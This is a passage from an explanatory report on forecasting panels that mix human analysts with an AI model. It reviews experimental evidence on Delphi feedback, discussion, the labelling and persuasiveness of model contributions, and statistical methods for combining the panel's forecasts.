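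At most, participants changed just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy didn't improve. Neither the number of answers shown nor the variety of the reasons affected accuracy. People who were initially unsure were no more likely to change their answers than confident people, but those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed theirs more often.

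The experiment's design makes this result look worse for Delphi than it is. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right to begin with, so the majority they saw was usually wrong and they were usually right to keep their answers. Equal numbers of good and bad changes also mean that people who were wrong were more likely to switch. If 70 out of 100 people are right and five on each side switch, then 7% of those who were right have moved, compared with 17% of those who were wrong. In a real Delphi, where participants would see the panel's own majority, the same tendencies might have improved accuracy. Yes/no answers also hide small shifts of opinion, and Bolger and colleagues note that people usually change their answers much more in real Delphi surveys.

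The participants' reluctance to change their answers matches the usual finding in advice experiments. A panel can have both this problem and pressure to agree. Most members may ignore good arguments, while the few who change their answers follow the majority.

### Feeding back medians or reasons

A median shows members where the group stands but doesn't help them judge whether the group is right. Bolger and Wright therefore recommend asking members for detailed reasons and using those as the feedback, since reasons are the best available clue to the right answer.

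The early evidence on sharing reasons is disappointing. In a 1968 RAND experiment, panel members whose estimates fell outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the staff returned a summary of these with the median and quartiles. A control group received only the numbers. Dalkey found that the reasons did not improve accuracy. But his students were guessing at facts such as the number of telephones in Africa, without access to any source, so one person's reasons could seldom contain a fact that would settle the matter for another. He noted that he had fed back only more opinions, and that hard information might have a different effect. "Tanker arrivals fell in March" gives the other analysts information they can check, while "I feel prices are heading up" only adds another opinion.

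Reasons can also persuade people to accept bad advice. Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Lyn Van Swol and Janet Sniezek in which people accepted advice much more readily when it came with reasons, and written reasons were more persuasive than reasons given face to face. On one question in the 2023 experiment, changes for the worse far outnumbered changes for the better. An AI model can produce a page of polished argument for any forecast, so the facilitator of a hybrid panel should limit every contribution to the same short length and ask for facts with their sources.

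Dalkey also suggested weakening the pull of the median by telling each member only his or her own position in the distribution, such as "higher than 80% of the group". This would give outliers a reason to think again without giving them a number to move to. A facilitator could get a similar effect by sending the reasons first, collecting a revised estimate, and only then showing the median and collecting a second revision. The difference between the two revisions would show how much the median changed the estimates. Nobody appears to have tested this on a hybrid panel.

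The form in which members give their answers may matter as much as the feedback they receive. Thirty of Dalkey's students gave quartiles for each answer, much like the ranges in the IDEA protocol, and then saw the group's quartiles. Their medians improved on ten questions and got worse on only one, the largest improvement in the series. There was no control group for comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

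### When opinions converge and accuracy doesn't

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested feedback that showed estimates without the reasons for them. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each student to estimate the answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times per question. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and nothing on the rest. The researchers paid for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

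Both kinds of feedback greatly reduced the differences between estimates, but neither significantly reduced the error of the group as a whole. The true value moved nearer the edge of the group's range. On average, an observer had to include about one more person's estimate on each side of the middle before the range contained the true value. The students also became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the arithmetic with a theorem about squared errors:

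error of the group's mean = average error of the individuals − diversity of their estimates

If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. In the gasoline table, when everyone moves halfway to the mean, the analysts' average Brier score improves from 0.243 to 0.219, while the score of their mean forecast stays at 0.212. An organisation that compares only its experts' individual scores between rounds could conclude that the feedback worked even though the panel's forecast hasn't changed.

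The statistic used for feedback also matters. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006. The median of the students' first estimates was 170, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 838. Feeding back the mean can therefore steer a group towards a number that hardly any member believes. In this case it happened to help somewhat, because most students had guessed too low and the inflated mean drew them upwards.

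The Zurich results come from six questions and one university, a narrow basis for a general warning about social influence. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced them with simulated individuals and concluded that influence can't be called good or bad overall, because its effect depends on how accurate and how varied the opinions are at the start.

### A member at the centre

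The effect of feedback also depends on who influences whom. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where nobody has a special position, a centralised network, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds.

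Later work found that a central member can also help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They describe the group's final estimate as

final estimate = ω × (central member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first estimates)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when one person decides everything. Centralised influence tended to reduce the group's error when most first estimates were low and a few were wildly high, as in the Zurich murder question. In that case the plain mean is so poor that following one ordinary member is often an improvement. When the estimates were spread more evenly around their centre, centralised influence tended to increase the error. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, and a panel that uses the median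 already has protection against wild guesses, so a forecasting panel probably has less to gain from a central member than these groups did.

A model that advises every analyst separately occupies much the same position as the central member. If all five analysts move halfway to the model's 75%, their mean becomes 64.5%, which is what the formula gives when ω is 0.5 and the model takes the central member's place. In an anonymous round, where the model is one of six equal members, the mean of the first estimates is 57.5%. The anonymous round therefore includes the model without putting it at the centre. This stops working if the analysts also consult the same model in private, because the model's forecast will then also affect the group median they see through their own estimates.

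The comparison is imperfect because in Almaatouq and colleagues' theory any member is equally likely to end up at the centre, whereas an organisation chooses a model for its record. If the model is much more accurate than the analysts, a large ω will usually improve the forecast. But when the model is badly wrong, the analysts may share its mistake and, as in Zurich, agreement may make them more confident in it. None of these network experiments included an AI model, so we can only infer how a hybrid panel would behave.

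### Whether to label the model's contribution

A facilitator who removes the analysts' names has to decide whether to remove the model's name too. The decision affects both the people who read the model's reasons and the model, which reads theirs.

The evidence for models is more direct. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same language model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The standard prompt marked one answer as the model's own and the other as another agent's, while the anonymous prompt presented both as opinions from unnamed agents. Since both answers came from the same model, an unbiased model should on average be about as likely to keep its own as to adopt the other. The table shows the results on medical exam questions when the two answers differed.

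| Model | Adopted the other answer: labelled | Adopted the other answer: anonymous | Kept its own answer: labelled | Kept its own answer: anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 80% | 51% | 19% | 49% |
| Qwen-7B | 71% | 50% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 51% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 41% | 49% | 48% |

The labels pushed models towards the other agent's answer in 18 of the 20 pairings of five models with four sets of questions. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen-32B 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but also 15% less likely to accept a correction. That is a net benefit for a model whose first answer is usually right. Choi and colleagues also found that the distortions built up over longer debates, which is another reason to run few rounds.

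These were small models answering questions with known answers, and the labels distinguished "mine" from "another agent's", not "human" from "AI". Equal treatment is also the right standard only between copies of one model. An analyst with tanker data, for example, deserves more than equal weight. Still, the remedy takes no extra work. When the facilitator runs the model again with the panel's reasons, they can include the model's own first reasons in the same list without marking them as its own. This is also consistent with the geography experiment, in which a model that could see its own first answer tended to keep it, though nobody has tested whether the remedy works for probabilities.

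The label seems to matter less to human readers than one might expect. Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice experiment suggested this, and Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with persuasive messages about public policy. They showed about 1,600 Americans text written by an AI model, and told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the label they saw, but it had no significant effect on how far the message changed their views. Neither experiment involved professionals working alongside a model they knew to match superforecasters, and the label might well matter more on such a panel.

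Hiding the label also withholds useful information from the analysts. An analyst who has already asked a chatbot about gasoline prices may mistake an unlabelled entry that makes the same points for independent confirmation. With a label, he could see that he is probably hearing from the same source twice.

The facilitator may not be able to hide the model, because its style can give it away. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary readers could not tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones. But Jenna Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognising AI-written text. A majority vote of five such people misjudged only one of 300 articles. Many analysts now use these models every day, so they may recognise the model's entry from a sentence or two. Editing all the reasons into one plain format would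 remove some of the clues, but the breadth of the research might still reveal the model.

A reasonable compromise is to tell members from the start that one entry comes from a model, leave the entries unlabelled during the rounds, and reveal which it was after the final estimates. The facilitator can use the members' lists of AI tools to decide whom to warn that an entry may share a source with their own research. Before the reveal, the facilitator can ask each analyst to guess which entry is the model's. With six entries, one of them the analyst's own, a random guess would be right one time in five. If the analysts do much better than that over a number of questions, they could recognise the model's entry, and the facilitator should treat the panel's revisions as though it had been labelled throughout.

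## Running a discussion that includes a model

In an anonymous Delphi round, panelists can't question each other directly. If an analyst on the gasoline panel writes that two refineries will be back by April, the others can't ask which two, or whether the analyst means the start of the month or the end. They have to wait for the next summary, and the facilitator may not pass the question on. Later protocols therefore brought back some discussion so that panelists could check that they understand the question in the same way, share evidence that only some of them have, and test the reasons behind the estimates.

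A model can help the discussion by researching a disputed point in minutes, but it can also out-argue the people on the panel when it is wrong.

### The discussion step in IDEA

IDEA puts the discussion between two private estimates. After the first, the facilitator shows the group a chart of everyone's estimates, without names, together with the written reasons. Members then discuss them by email or in person. The facilitator asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them and asks the group to consider how it could be wrong, but never asks it to agree. Each member then privately sends a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, call this combining judgments mathematically rather than behaviourally. As in Delphi, the group can produce an answer without its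 members having to agree. IDEA's developers have used it in conservation, biosecurity and intelligence analysis, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*.

One exchange from the Great Barrier Reef study illustrates what discussion can and can't do. Hemming and colleagues had asked how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find per two-minute tow at Rib Reef. When the facilitator asked to hear from both ends of the range, one participant wrote that the 2015 count had been 0.05 per tow and that a more than tenfold increase was unlikely. Eight days later, another participant noticed that they had placed Rib Reef too close to the wrong town, and lowered their best guess to 4. The survey found 0.14. The discussion had corrected a mistake about geography, but the new guess was still 80 times the 2015 count that the first participant had quoted.

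### What discussion did for people's estimates

In the reef study, the researchers randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups, which discussed the 14 questions by email for ten days. The facilitator collected the comments and sent them round each day. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round, and 44 of them changed at least one best estimate. Thirty-six of those 44 became more accurate overall. But the median participant revised only three best estimates out of the 13 that the researchers could score.

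The group average also became more accurate in six of the eight groups. If discussion made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about one time in seven. The groups' ranges, which were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

Hemming and colleagues also found that a facilitator has little reason to give the best-known experts more time in the discussion. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, while the women's did so 81% of the time.

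The repliCATS project used IDEA on a larger scale. In 18 months, its groups judged whether 3,000 published social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students and young researchers in psychology, worked in groups of five. They spent about 15 minutes on each finding alone and another 15 discussing it in person.

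After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates were more accurate, 121 were less accurate and 250 had not changed. The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell by 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.04), and 20 of the 25 people improved. Facilitators had asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion of that finding. Fraser and colleagues still expected some participants to know the published results, so part of the improvement may come from remembered answers rather than better reasoning.

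Neither study had a control group that answered twice without discussion. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) included one. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as how tall the tallest building in the world is. Some answered twice on their own. Others answered, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answered again in private. The students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question, while those who chatted improved on 12 of the 16. On the tallest building, the typical error in one set of groups fell from 2,093 feet to 948, while for students working alone it fell from 1,770 to 1,673.

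This is good evidence that interaction helps, but the benefit may have come mostly from seeing other people's estimates. The chat page displayed everyone's first estimates, so a student who had guessed 600 feet could see that the others had guessed much higher. The reef and repliCATS groups also saw one another's estimates. In the repliCATS experiment, about two-thirds of the changes were improvements, close to the 64% that Dalkey found for group medians after feedback that was usually just numbers. None of the three studies had a group that saw the estimates but couldn't discuss them, so we can't tell how much discussion added.

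### Why RAND's groups gained less

RAND found that face-to-face discussion often made the group's answer worse. This was partly because its discussion groups had to agree on an answer, whereas participants in all three later studies gave private estimates at the end. Someone who loses an argument in an IDEA group can still submit the number they believe.

The studies also measured different things. RAND scored the group's answer, while Gürçay and colleagues mainly compared individual students' errors, which can shrink even when the group's average doesn't improve. When Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zurich data with their own tests, they found that social influence had helped there too. They saw this as a correction to Lorenz and colleagues, but both findings can be right because the Zurich study assessed the group as a whole.

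The reef data fit this explanation. When individuals changed a best estimate, they typically got closer to the truth 67% of the time, but a group's average got closer only 52% of the time when it changed.

Discussion, like Delphi feedback, improves the group's answer only if the members further from the truth move more. This happened in the Pennsylvania experiment, where the most accurate member of each group changed less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, and the least accurate changed more on all of them. Some of this is automatic, because the worst guess is often the most extreme and so has the furthest to move. But people also had some sense of their own ignorance. Groups in which members asked for an expert or questioned one another's claims tended to be less accurate, and Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people asked when they rightly felt they didn't know.

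An organisation that reports a pooled forecast should therefore expect discussion to help less than the individual results suggest. Discussion is most worthwhile when the first estimates differ widely for a reason that talking can resolve, such as an ambiguous question or a fact that only one member knows.

### Models discussing forecasts with models

Human panels can't show how a model behaves in a discussion. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested groups of three models on 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of them. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question and gave either all three to every model or a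 different one to each. The table shows the log loss of the group's median forecast, where lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | All had the same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Each had a different piece | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | All had the same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
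| Three copies of one model | Each had a different piece | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one significant improvement is small. The geometric average of the probabilities the group gave to what actually happened rose from about 61% to 62%. The p-value is also above 0.0125, the threshold under the usual correction for four tests.

The difference between mixed groups and copies is somewhat more convincing. When all the models had the same information, mixed groups improved by 0.020 and copies got worse by 0.020. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.016 for that 0.040 gap, if the two sets of changes are unrelated. The copies also serve as a rough control for answering twice, since they too got a second look at the question and didn't improve.

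The experiment shows little about why the mixed groups improved. The improvement was about the same when the models all had the same information as when each had different information, though one would expect them to gain most in the second case. The likely reason is that the information wasn't useful, so sharing it couldn't help. Gemini had condensed it from comments on Metaculus, and before any discussion, models that had all of it did not forecast significantly better than models that had none. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen on the gasoline panel, where one analyst's tanker data could change the answer.

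A second experiment also favoured mixed groups. Carro and colleagues had panels of models judge which of two scientific claims was true, after instructing some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the seven judges were drawn from different models. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not fully explain the better result.

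Among the copies, whether a judge changed its answer depended on whether it was in the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%). The reverse was true in mixed panels of seven, where 11% of correct minority judges changed their answers, compared with 28% of incorrect ones.

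Carro and colleagues also tested IDEA's assumption that members need not reach a consensus. When three copies of a model were required to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, with the largest drop in panels that had started with a correct majority. Without that requirement, accuracy hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence for leaving members free to disagree, although it comes from models with artificial beliefs.

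### Groups of people and models

Carro and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which people and language models discussed a question together. The 507 participants judged the same kind of scientific claims. Most first read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each claim. Some then discussed the question in an online chat of two to four people, while others joined a chat with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned one model to each side and gave the models three turns of at most 50 words. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to people or models.

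The chats made almost no difference to accuracy, which went from 63% to 62% in the groups of people and from 54% to 57% in the mixed groups. Neither change was significant. The mixed groups were already less accurate before the chats, so their lower final score is not evidence for or against the models.

On a real panel, a model would give its own judgment. In this experiment, the researchers assigned the two models opposing claims to defend, so neither could do so or sway the group unopposed. The results suggest that two short, opposed contributions from models do little harm, but they don't show what effect one capable model would have if it argued freely for its own forecast.

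### How persuasive models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

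The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at major international tournaments. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They were still 4.1 points behind it.

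The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 90 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This study differs from a forecasting panel in that the participants were not experts, the policies had no correct answer, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. But knowing more about the issue protected people only a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information, which a facilitator would ask a model to provide too.

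Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a panel usually collects its second estimates within days, and the study didn't measure how the effect changes in that time.

### Does the better argument come from the better forecaster?

A persuasive model can mislead a discussion, because people are not persuaded only by good evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which compared 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far it moved people. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could also hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

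In the repliCATS experiment, Wintle and colleagues found that participants who gave a wider variety of reasons tended to be more accurate. Thinking of several different reasons takes a person knowledge and effort, but a model can produce a dozen for any forecast. The panel can therefore learn little from the length of a model's list about whether its forecast is right.

Carro and colleagues' results are more encouraging, at least when both sides are argued. Among people who read a debate and then judged the claims on their own, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Another group talked to a single model that defended one claim, which was true in some conversations and false in others. That group's accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but its average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

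The comparison isn't perfect, because the people who read debates started out less accurate and had more room to improve, and their final accuracy of 58% was not far above guessing. Still, the true side convinced more people when an equally capable opponent had equal space, and a model arguing alone made people more confident but no more accurate. A panel's model would presumably be right more often than that one, which had to defend false claims as well as true ones, but the members can't tell from its arguments which of its forecasts are bad.

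### Rules for the model's turn

Nobody seems to have tested a full set of rules for a model's part in a forecasting discussion. The table lists five rules, with the evidence for each.

| Rule | On the gasoline panel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speak after the people | The facilitator posts the model's entry once the analysts have exchanged their reasons | Inferred from advice experiments, in which people who decided first were less influenced by bad advice |
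| Argue both sides | Two entries of equal length, one for a price above $4.00 and one for a price below it | Tested by Carro and colleagues on people judging scientific claims, not on forecasts |
| Keep to the people's length | About 50 words a turn, if that is what the analysts write | Tested by Hackenburg and colleagues for persuasion, together with a limit on speed; not tested for accuracy |
| Make few claims and give sources | Two or three facts that the analysts can check | Inferred from the link between the number of claims and persuasion |
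| Say what would change the estimate | "An announced release from the government's oil reserve would take me below 60%" | Inferred |

Having the model speak after the people creates two problems. The order reveals which entry is the model's, even if the facilitator leaves the entries unlabelled. The last speaker may also have an advantage. Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The facilitator can offset this advantage by giving the people another turn after the model's.

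Running the model twice, once to argue each side, is probably better than asking it for a balanced summary. Carro and colleagues used a separate copy for each side, and a model that has already estimated 75% might write a weak case against its own estimate. But if the evidence supports a 95% chance, two equally long entries may make the question look open and pull the analysts towards 50%. The facilitator should therefore keep the model's probability on the chart, next to everyone else's.

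The length limit also has drawbacks. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and felt they had learned less by a similar margin. If a panel's model is much more accurate than its members, some of what the limit removes would have improved their forecasts. One compromise is to keep the model's entry short but let analysts ask a fixed number of questions about particular claims, with the same length limit on each answer. Speed matters less in a discussion that runs over days, because everyone has time to read. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, so a word limit alone may not be enough.

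Asking the model what would change its estimate gives the analysts something definite to look for and helps the facilitator judge later revisions. If the model answered that a release of oil would lower its forecast, but instead lowers it after an analyst calls 75% "far too high", the facilitator has reason to suspect that the model was deferring to the analyst. The facilitator can also check the answer in advance by telling a fresh run of the model that the government has announced a release. If the forecast stays at 75%, the panel shouldn't rely on the model's answer about what would change its estimate.

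## Combining the estimates into one forecast

After the last round, the facilitator combines the panel's private estimates into one number, using a formula fixed in advance. This step needs more care with a hybrid panel than with a human one, because a model can supply as many estimates as the facilitator asks for, and people who have consulted it may share its errors.

### Mean, median and average log-odds

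Suppose the gasoline panel also has to forecast whether the average April price will exceed $4.25. The people's combined estimate is 45% and the model's is 20%. The mean and median are both 32.5%, since they are always equal for two numbers.

A third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

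log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In log-odds, the people's 45% becomes −0.20 and the model's 20% becomes −1.39. The average is −0.79, which converts back to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

The results are close because neither forecast is extreme. If the people's forecast were 50% and the model's 1%, the mean would be 25.5% and the log-odds method would give 9%. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 1% is as large a step as going from 50% to 33%, so a very confident member has more influence. That helps if the confidence is justified. But a single estimate of 0% makes the combined forecast 0% whatever the other estimates are, so a facilitator who uses log-odds should first limit every estimate to a range such as 1% to 99%.

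With more than two estimates, the median protects best against gross mistakes, like the 60 that one participant in the reef study entered instead of 0.6. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was within nine pounds of the truth, and he recommended the median for that kind of problem. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many comparisons since then and finds little agreement on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. When estimates vary a lot, a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest is a reasonable compromise.

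### Extremising

All these methods give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but sometimes the best answer lies outside that range. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that the drawn coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

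Suppose two forecasters both say 67%. If they watched the same coin flip, the right combined answer is still 67%. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the right answer is 80%. Any average of their forecasts gives 67% in both cases.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The correct factor is exactly 2 for the separate coin flips and 1 for the shared flip. In the $4.25 example, a factor of 1.5 changes the average log-odds from −0.79 to −1.19, which lowers the forecast from 31% to about 23%.

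Satopää and colleagues point out that the estimates alone can't show which factor is right, because the two forecasters say 67% whether or not their evidence overlaps. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the general rule that a panel should average evidence that overlaps and add up evidence that doesn't. Extremising has improved forecasts of international events in studies of human forecasters, who presumably each knew something the others didn't.

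The members of a hybrid panel probably share much of their information, because the analysts and the model read much of the same news and have all seen the same reasons after a discussion. Extremising then counts the same evidence twice. In the example, the extremised forecast of 23% has a better expected Brier score than 31% only if the true chance is below about 27%.

The usual method of extremising can move the forecast in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose something happens 5% of the time, and two forecasters with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 15%. Their evidence together justifies 37%, but extremising their average by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 7%, because the method pushes the estimate away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. A panel should therefore extremise only if a factor chosen on some of its past questions has improved its forecasts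 on others.

### The best weight for two forecasters

So far the people and the model have had equal weight. If one is more accurate, it should get more weight, but how much more also depends on how similar their errors are.

Take the April price itself. Suppose the people's errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of h = $0.20 and the model's a spread of a = $0.15. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and the correlation between their errors is r. If the model gets weight w and the people get 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

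(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Setting the slope of this expression with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (h² − rha) ÷ (h² + a² − 2rha)

This is the two-forecaster case of a result that J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969. With r = 0.3, the weight on the model is 0.031 ÷ 0.0445, or about 0.70, and the combined forecast has a spread of 13.6 cents, compared with 15 cents for the model alone, even though the people are considerably less accurate. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the correlation rises.

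| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Spread with the best weight | Spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 12.0 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 13.6 cents | 14.2 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 14.4 cents | 15.2 cents |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 15.0 cents | 16.4 cents |

At a correlation of 0.75, the people's forecasts add nothing. In general, this happens when r = a ÷ h, the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. At higher correlations, the formula gives the people a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast away from theirs. Few organisations will measure a correlation well enough to justify that, so zero is a more sensible minimum weight.

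On yes/no questions, the correlation between two forecasters' errors will usually be much higher than 0.3, because an outcome that surprises one tends to surprise the other. If both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both are wrong by 70 points. But combining forecasts helps at higher correlations when the two forecasters are about equally accurate, as the best AI systems and superforecasters now are. If their accuracy is equal, the best weight for each is one half at any correlation below 1, and the combined Brier score is the individual score times (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, combining them improves the score by 5%.

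### What copying costs

If the analysts in the gasoline example copy the model completely, each analyst's record improves, because their spread falls from 20 cents to 15. But the combined forecast gets worse, from 13.6 cents to 15, because the panel now has only the model's forecast. This is a realistic danger, since 24 of the 42 people with AI in the Berkeley pilot adopted the model's answer.

Partial copying does less harm. Suppose the people move halfway to the model. Their spread falls to 14.2 cents, and the correlation of their errors with the model's rises from 0.3 to 0.74. If the facilitator then averages the two forecasts equally, the model's effective weight is 0.75. That is close to the ideal 0.70, so the combined spread is still about 13.6 cents. If the facilitator had already given the model a weight of 0.70, its effective weight would be 0.85 and the combined spread 13.9 cents.

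The loss is small here because the people move uniformly and the model really is better. On a real panel, each person moves by a different amount, so people's last estimates before seeing the model's forecast are still the safest inputs.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the table, equal weights do nearly as well as the best weights when the correlation is low. Studies of economic and business forecasts have found for decades that simple averages often beat carefully calculated weights, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted average came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on a large collection of data series. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) repeats the finding that Bates and Granger's weights do poorly in practice.

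Part of the explanation is that the organisation has to estimate h, a and r from past questions. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the gain from the ideal weights is often so small that estimation errors cancel it. In the gasoline example, with a correlation of 0.3, setting the weight at 0.9 instead of the ideal 0.70 gives a spread of 14.2 cents, the same as equal weights. The standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.64 ÷ √n after n past questions. With ten questions it is 0.20, so the estimated weight is typically as far from the ideal as equal weights are. With a hundred questions it is 0.06, and estimated weights should do better than equal ones.

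That calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. A developer may replace a model several times while the panel collects a hundred resolved questions, and the old record then comes from a different forecaster. But equal weights work well only if no member forecasts very poorly. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate forecasts can make a simple average worse, so it makes sense to select members strictly without worrying much about their exact weights.

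### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known attempt to justify unequal weights by testing the experts. For each test question, often called a seed question, every expert gives three values that, in the expert's view, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Each expert's weight is then calculated from two scores.

The calibration score measures how well these percentages match reality. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above. The analyst compares the actual proportions s with the expected proportions p using

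I = Σ sⱼ × ln(sⱼ ÷ pⱼ)

and then calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, this is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range common to all the experts. It stops people from earning weight with ranges so wide that they could hardly be wrong.

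Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the sum of those products for all experts. The analyst can also exclude anyone below a minimum calibration score, and usually chooses the minimum that gives the best combined forecast on the test questions.

The calibration score falls steeply as the number of misses grows. In this table, the misses are split evenly between answers that are too high and too low, and the other answers are split evenly above and below the middle value.

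| Answers outside the expert's 90% ranges, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

Suppose a panel has three experts with 4, 6 and 10 misses and equal information scores. The first gets 86% of the weight, the second 14% and the third almost none. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues object in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) that such methods often give all the weight to a single expert. The organisation then pays for a whole panel but uses one person's opinion, and loses the benefit of the experts' errors cancelling out.

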